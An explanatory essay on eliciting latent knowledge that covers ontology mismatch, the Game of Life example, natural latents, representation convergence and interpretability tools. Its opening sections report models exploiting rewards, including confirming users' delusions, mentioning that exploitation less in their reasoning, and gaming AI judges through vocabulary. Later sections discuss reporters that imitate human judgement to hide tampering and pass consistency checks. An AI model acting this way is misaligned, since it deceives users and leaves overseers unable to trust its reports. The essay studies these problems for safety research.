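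Most of the prompts that led to frequent exploitation described it openly. One instructed the model to use the records to sort users into sceptics and believers, then debunk the idea for the first group and confirm it for the second. Biddulph and Carroll found that models trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights to raise the reward, exploited the rewards at similar rates but mentioned doing so less consistently in their written reasoning. When another language model deleted the offending instructions from the prompts, exploitation generally fell and performance on the intended task improved.

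So a search through text can discover a strategy that people can read and edit. It is more doubtful that text can hold as much as weights. In two of the three tasks, no prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning. *LUDIUS* (2026), a test of how robots deal with people in everyday situations, found that adjusting one model's weights added 13.3 percentage points to the best prompt's result. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) tried to match a small model's readiness to endorse users' actions to human responses, but GEPA used a budget of about 8,000 evaluations without ever improving on the original prompt.

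The search did better on a set of mathematics problems in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), where GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's score from 85.2 to 90.8 percent. Part of the improvement came from instructions to write answers in the form the marking scheme required, such as exact values instead of decimals, which taught the model no mathematics.

Prompts can also fill up with notes on particular tests. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026), a prompt for computer tasks grew from 5 lines to 195, and much of the new text recorded file paths, error messages and fixes for individual tasks. A person judging this prompt as a theory of how computers work would presumably give it a low prior. GEPA's score doesn't include a prior, so a note that helps on the test stays in.

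People also can't always tell from reading an instruction what it will make a model do. Some harmless-looking text that survived Biddulph and Carroll's clean-up still caused a little exploitation. An instruction to use words like "quantum" and "surveillance" tended to make the model confirm users' delusions, although it mentioned neither. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a revised prompt that raised an AI judge's pass rate from 23.1 to 80.0 percent by using vocabulary the judge rated highly, without making the system more precise at identifying defects. Imitative generalization has a similar weakness because its optimiser searches for candidates that score well on a model of what people find plausible. A candidate could score well by exploiting that model's mistakes, and the fresh human judgements in the third step would have to catch it.

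GEPA differs most from the proposal in who reads the instructions. Its reader is a language model with its own knowledge and habits, so the prompt only has to describe what the model wouldn't do anyway. In an early version of the word-chain task, the model already left out criticism of its own work, and the optimised prompt didn't mention doing so. In imitative generalization, the reader is a person or a model imitating one, so *z* has to contain anything people don't know, in a form they can use. Biddulph and Carroll's tasks didn't test this, because the researchers had built the exploitable rewards themselves and could recognise the strategies when they read them.

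## The objection that the best model may lack familiar concepts

An optimiser searching for the best forecasts may discard the concepts people care about. In the husky example this did little harm, because the opaque rule could still identify breeds. But the vault's owners have to determine whether the diamond is there, so they need more than a forecast of the footage.

Christiano and colleagues call this problem *ontology mismatch*. An *ontology* is the set of things and concepts in terms of which a person or a model represents the world. The mismatch is their counterexample to imitative generalization:

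1. The builder hopes that the search will change only part of the human model. People would learn how transistors behave, for example, and keep their nodes for "diamond" and "robber".
2. The search favours better forecasts, and with enough data these outweigh people's preference for a familiar picture. In the worst case, the winning net has no node for a diamond or a robber.
3. People who adopt this net can still forecast the footage, because the footage is one of its nodes. They don't know how to use it to say whether the diamond is in the vault.
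4. They can therefore label an episode only by going back to their old picture of the world, which misses any attack that depends on what the new one captures.
5. The labels then never cover the cases that separate the direct translator from a reporter that does its best inference in the best model people understand.

The winning net may also keep a node labelled "diamond" but change what it stands for. Christiano and colleagues consider this just as bad, and worse if nobody notices. For example, the node might now track only whether the camera will show a diamond, because that is enough to make the forecasts. The owners would trust the node and label an episode "safe" even if the camera was pointed at a photograph of the diamond.

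Christiano and colleagues argued only that the second step could plausibly happen. They were also unsure how much of the remaining difficulty comes from mismatched concepts, and said it might be 50 percent or 5 percent.

### Atoms, societies and disorder

The standard example of a mismatch is an AI that uses a deeper theory of matter, representing only atoms where people think of solid objects. Christiano and colleagues find such cases useful for building simple examples but don't expect to encounter them. If one did arise, doing science should work unusually well, and a suitable training penalty would probably pick out the right translation fairly easily.

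An AI could also use broader concepts than people do. Suppose a predictor forecasts crime across a city from principles about how ideas and habits spread, without representing what any one person wants, and a diamond's owners ask whether their guard plans to steal it. A translation from the predictor's concepts to theirs should exist, since the predictor can also forecast what individual people will say. But that translation may be so roundabout that training instead produces a reporter that gives the answer a person would have given.

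Christiano and colleagues worry most about messy mismatches, in which the AI's internal structures are neither finer nor coarser than human concepts and may not look like concepts at all. Rules of thumb might be so mixed up with beliefs about particular things that nobody could separate them. A predictor might reason directly from a mass of correlations that captures something important about the world but has no levels, so nothing in it corresponds to atoms making up a chair. People would have no words for such structures, and there might be no short explanation of them.

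Christiano and colleagues offer modest evidence for this. They point out that large language models contain some structures that researchers recognise and many that they don't. The same would be true if the models mostly used human concepts that researchers hadn't found yet. Christiano and colleagues accept that this is plausible and object only to being confident of it, especially for models that surpass human abilities.

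### A world made of cells

In an appendix, Christiano and colleagues work out one mismatch in detail, using John Conway's Game of Life. Its world is a grid of cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, a dead cell with exactly three comes alive, and all other cells die or stay dead.

The predictor has learned these rules and represents every cell. People see only the number of live cells in each square of 1,000 by 1,000, and they explain what they see with seven kinds of object. These are five of them:

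| Object | Live cells | What it does | Where people think it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Varies | Grows and shrinks at random | Collisions between objects |
| Stable | Varies | Stays still | Active regions, on 10% of steps |
| A | 4 | Stays still | Active regions, on 5% of steps |
| D | 5 | Moves diagonally | Active regions, on 2% of steps |
| E | 13 | Moves along a row or column | Active regions, on 0.1% of steps |

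Each familiar object corresponds to a precise pattern of cells. Object D, for instance, is the five-cell pattern known as a glider. The predictor considers every history *h* of the cells that fits the counts so far, gives it a probability *P*(*h*), and runs it forward. Someone then asks how likely it is that a D will be at a certain place at a certain time. The two reporters calculate different sums:

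- The direct translator adds up *P*(*h*) over the histories in which the glider's pattern is at that place.
- The human simulator adds up *P*(*h*) × *H*(D | counts in *h*) over all the histories, where *H* is the probability that people would give after seeing only the counts.

The human simulator and the direct translator give the same answers as long as the cell counts reveal what is on the grid. *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life*, a working note that preceded the ARC report, describes an attack that breaks this agreement. People send a glider across the grid to carry out a test, and protect its path with thick walls of still cells. An adversary turns part of a wall into a churning "soup" that regulates its own cell count. The counts look the same as those of a solid wall, so the human simulator reports that the wall is intact, while the direct translator answers from the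 cells themselves and reports soup.

Honest reporting can also require a larger translator and more computation when the familiar objects are larger. For an object with a million cells, the direct translator has to store the whole pattern and check every cell. People may still describe the object with a rule as short as "moves diagonally". According to Christiano and colleagues, the translator's size and computation grow in proportion to the number of cells, while the human simulator's grow more slowly. With large enough objects, a penalty on either size or computation would therefore favour the human simulator.

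This case shows that a mismatch can favour the wrong reporter even when an exact translation exists and an outsider could write it down. It is weaker evidence about real networks, because the predictor here follows the rules perfectly and has a deeper theory of matter, a kind of mismatch Christiano and colleagues consider unlikely.

### How would anyone recognise the right translation?

The builder can reply that the search has already found the new net, so people only have to work out what its parts mean, not discover it by doing science. Christiano and colleagues compare this to aliens handing us the code of a simulation we live in, along with a computer to run it and a program that turns it into video. Finding the simulation's rules unaided might have taken civilisation tens of thousands of years. With the code, we could watch ourselves walk around while the simulation ran, and look for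 the parts that changed as we moved. Once somebody found the true correspondence between the simulation's parts and what we see, it might be obviously right, and the whole job might take only a few years.

If people can recognise the right translation, they can also train a reporter to produce it. Christiano and colleagues find this hopeful, but they say it returns them to the original problem, in which people and their assistants have a model that forecasts well and try to find out what it implies about the diamond. People can label some clear cases and search for a translation that fits them, but the human simulator fits them too. To make progress, the builder has to explain how people would recognise the right translation for any net they might receive. The procedure could be far too slow to use, as long as the explanation would convince a careful reader that a team with enough time would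 succeed.

Simple rules for recognising it fail in the Game of Life. One rule is that translation should agree with what people know about how objects behave. Let *C* translate a board of cells into human objects, let *F* run the cells forward, and let *G* apply the human rules for objects. The rule then requires

*C*(*F*(*s*)) = *G*(*C*(*s*))

for every board *s*. But a translation that turns every board into an empty grid satisfies this perfectly, since an empty grid stays empty. *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life* adds a stranger possibility, that the translation represents the whole world as the workings of a computer built from human objects, because people's rules for those objects are especially reliable.

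If people instead rejected translations that sound absurd, they could reject correct ones. In the same example, people don't know about patterns that keep producing gliders, and think gliders emerge from soup by chance. The correct translation may be that a billion gliders are about to emerge from one patch, which seems practically impossible to them.

Comparing a reporter's answers to similar questions looks more promising. Suppose two episodes in the vault are almost identical, but the tampering is visible in only one. A reporter that mentions tampering only in that episode may be repeating what a person would notice. Christiano and colleagues expect that a bad reporter could learn to pass whatever consistency checks people can apply, and that this might take less computation than translating honestly. They describe their argument as far from conclusive, so they haven't ruled out this approach.

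Reading the network directly doesn't avoid the problem. If a single neuron (one of the network's small computing units) tracked the diamond, researchers could look at it. They would have to check that it didn't track whether *people think* there is a diamond, perhaps by studying its connections to other neurons. But if "diamond" corresponds to a very complicated function of the network's activity, researchers could find many such functions that fit the clear cases, including some that add the structure they were looking for when it isn't in the network. Christiano and colleagues say that a full statement of how to choose between these interpretations would be a plausible solution to the whole problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

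The owners of a real vault might not need a general rule for translating models. They could recognise the right translation of one particular model without being able to explain how. This would fall short of the worst-case standard, but it would protect the diamond. They are more likely to succeed if the model's concepts already resemble human ones.

### A guarantee that some concepts carry over

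Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove that under certain conditions one mind's concept must be present in another's. Suppose Alice and Bob each have a probabilistic model of the world. They agree about how likely every combination of two observations, *X*₁ and *X*₂, is, but they may explain the observations with different hidden variables, or *latents*. Each latent must satisfy a condition called *mediation*, which means that it accounts for everything the two observations have in common. Once its value is fixed, learning *X*₁ tells you nothing more about *X*₂:

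Pr(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = Pr(*X*₁ | Λ) × Pr(*X*₂ | Λ).

Alice's latent Λ is *natural* if it also satisfies *redundancy*, meaning that either observation alone is enough to work out its value. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is roughly natural. One region of the gas is enough to estimate the temperature accurately, and once the temperature is known, the detailed state of one region provides almost no information about a distant one.

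Wentworth and Lorell show that Alice can be certain of recovering her latent from Bob's, whatever latent he uses, exactly when hers is natural. If each observation reveals her latent, the observations share that information. Bob's latent accounts for everything they share, so it must contain that information too. Conversely, Bob could use either *X*₁ or *X*₂ as his latent. Alice can be certain of recovering her latent in both cases only if each observation reveals it, which is the redundancy condition.

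The result still holds approximately when the conditions hold approximately. If Bob's latent falls short of mediation by ε bits and each observation leaves at most δ bits of uncertainty about Alice's latent, then Bob's latent leaves at most ε + 2δ bits of uncertainty about Alice's. In one example, Carol flips a biased coin 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails was more common, and then repeats the process. Her second batch leaves about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side was more common in the first. Anyone who knows the coin's bias therefore has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side that was.

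Suppose Alice stands for people, Bob stands for the predictor, and the two observations are the camera's footage and the reading of a scale under the pedestal. In ordinary episodes, either observation reveals whether the diamond is there, so the predictor's latents must contain that information. In a hidden theft, neither does, so redundancy fails. If one episode in 1,000 is a hidden theft and the diamond is safe in the rest, each observation leaves only about 0.011 bits of uncertainty on average about whether the diamond is there, and the theorem allows the predictor's latents to leave about 0.023. Latents that distinguished no hidden thefts would leave 0.011 bits, which is within that limit. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the predictor represents the thefts, although it may.

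The theorem also doesn't show how to find the translation. Wentworth and Lorell say that two agents who want to communicate must still work out which words refer to which latents. Not every pair of observations has a natural latent. An exact one exists only if some quantity always takes the same value in both observations and accounts for everything they share.

### Do different networks learn the same concepts?

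Wentworth and Lorell argue that minds agree on concepts far more than their theorem requires. Babies learn a word from a few examples, which would be impossible if they had to consider every concept it could stand for. Different neural networks also seem to represent things in similar ways. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, that as models become more capable, they converge towards a shared statistical representation of the world, even when their designs and training data differ.

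To test whether networks converge on similar representations, researchers show two networks the same inputs and compare the resulting activity. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found two flaws in common measures of overall similarity. Wider networks score higher by chance, and choosing the best match among many layers raises the score further. Correcting for both removed most of the evidence for convergence in overall structure. Different networks still represented the same inputs as most alike, and *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) notes that this overlap keeps growing with model size.

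*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) disputes part of this, because the correction for choosing among layers can itself make a growing similarity disappear. Whether overall structure converges is therefore still open. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and found that untrained models were more alike (a similarity score of 0.864) than trained ones (0.612), so some of the similarity must come from the networks' shared design. After training, the models were mostly alike in how they represented their inputs, but less alike in how they reasoned from them.

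Growing agreement among networks about which inputs are alike is encouraging for translation, but it may not help detect tampering. Clips of a real diamond and of a flawless photograph of it are almost identical, and a network could group them together without missing anything visible. All these studies also compare networks with one another, and networks could agree on structures that people don't have. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that models trained on large datasets may develop similar useful structures without converging on reality.

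### Predicting orbits without gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a good forecaster has to learn the concepts that scientists use. They trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, on ten million simulated sequences of planets moving around a star. Its predictions explained more than 99.99 percent of the variation in the planets' positions, even for solar systems it hadn't seen.

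Vafa and colleagues then trained the model a little further to predict the force on each planet. A model that already tracked masses and distances should have learned this easily, because Newton's law gives the force from those quantities, but its predictions were poor. When they searched for the formula that best matched its predictions, they found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One formula depended on a single mass and ignored distance. The same search recovered Newton's law every time for a comparison model that was given the true masses, positions and velocities.

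Experiments with the board game Othello gave a similar result. Models trained on lists of moves nearly always suggested legal ones. When Vafa and colleagues trained one model further to draw the board, it often drew a board that was wrong but had the same legal moves as the real one. It seemed to have kept just enough of the position for the task it had learned.

This supports the premise that good forecasts don't require familiar concepts. It doesn't show that a model would conceal information it contains. If the vault's predictor keeps only enough information to forecast the footage, and a hidden theft never affects the footage, the predictor may contain no information about the theft, and then no reporter could reveal it. The test also measures which concepts a model uses when it learns a new task, but a model can contain information it doesn't use for that task.

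Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace the failure to design choices. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated them as unrelated symbols, so the model first had to learn which intervals were next to each other, and it learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues instead used continuous coordinates and added noise in training so that small errors wouldn't build up. Their transformers then learned accurate representations of the orbits. Those given a long stretch of the path fitted an ellipse to it, as Kepler did, while those given only the last few positions learned to represent forces, as Newton did.

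The ellipse-fitting model shows a small ontology mismatch, because it forecasts the orbit without a concept of force. Anyone who knows physics can still calculate a planet's acceleration from its path, so in this case the translation exists and is easy to check. The developers could also choose which concepts the model learned, but only because they already knew which ones they wanted. Nobody could do this for a transistor effect that no human has discovered.

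### What researchers can now read inside a network

Until recently, most researchers believed that individual neurons mix unrelated concepts, which would make networks closely resemble the messy case. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (2026) proposes the opposite as a working hypothesis. Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of the neurons in one open language model have one main function, if positive and negative activity count separately. In the image network that first made interpreting neurons seem hopeless, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were readable. After ordinary improvements to the network's design, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100 percent of them were easy to interpret.

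*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports a compatible result from work at Anthropic on what each neuron adds to a model's output. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of sampled cases. Researchers usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented related concepts.

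These results are encouraging evidence against a thoroughly messy mismatch between human concepts and those of today's language models. But these models learn mostly from human writing, so we would expect many of their concepts to be human. A predictor trained on sensor data might develop different ones. A readable neuron can also be ambiguous. One neuron in Shone and Dunlap's study adds the name "John" when the text is about the Gospel writer, but also when it is about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords. Similarly, a neuron that adds "diamond" could be responding to a diamond, a photograph of one, or a person's belief about one.

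Larger models also give people more to read. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, found that only a small share of neurons matters at any moment. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated one of their tests on 23 open models. The test keeps the most active neurons for each piece of text, switches off the rest, and allows the model's prediction error to rise by 2.9 percent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent as the models grew, but the largest model needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. Even if each neuron is readable, people still have to work out what thousands of them do together.

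For some safety work, a few neurons may be enough. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that selected neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples. But neurons can be used without labels, which the vault's owners lack. Shone and Dunlap also found that most of the methods they tested for making a model forget hazardous knowledge appeared to hide the knowledge instead, and neurons helped show how it was hidden.

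Anthropic's interpretability team no longer has a full explanation of a model's mechanisms as its main goal. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a shift towards work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. The team had found a full explanation difficult to reach, but translating internal activity into text was proving tractable. Anthropic already uses tools for this translation in its monitoring, though the team doesn't think they are reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier and explained it in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

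The need for such tools grows as models improve. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people learn less from reading what it writes. One tool for looking inside a model, the *Jacobian lens*, lists words for the concepts the model represents partway through its computation. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) improved the lens by grouping similar patterns of activity and discarding the groups that gave poor results. The new version more reliably showed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

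A tool that translates a network's activity into text needs suitable words, though it doesn't need a complete account of the network. If the vault's predictor represents a transistor effect that nobody has named, the lens may return only loosely related words, such as "voltage" and "memory", which the owners could easily take for a description of normal operation. Researchers could measure this risk in the Game of Life by training a predictor on cell counts alone, asking a team that has never seen the cells to translate the predictor's activity, and comparing the team's answers with the board.
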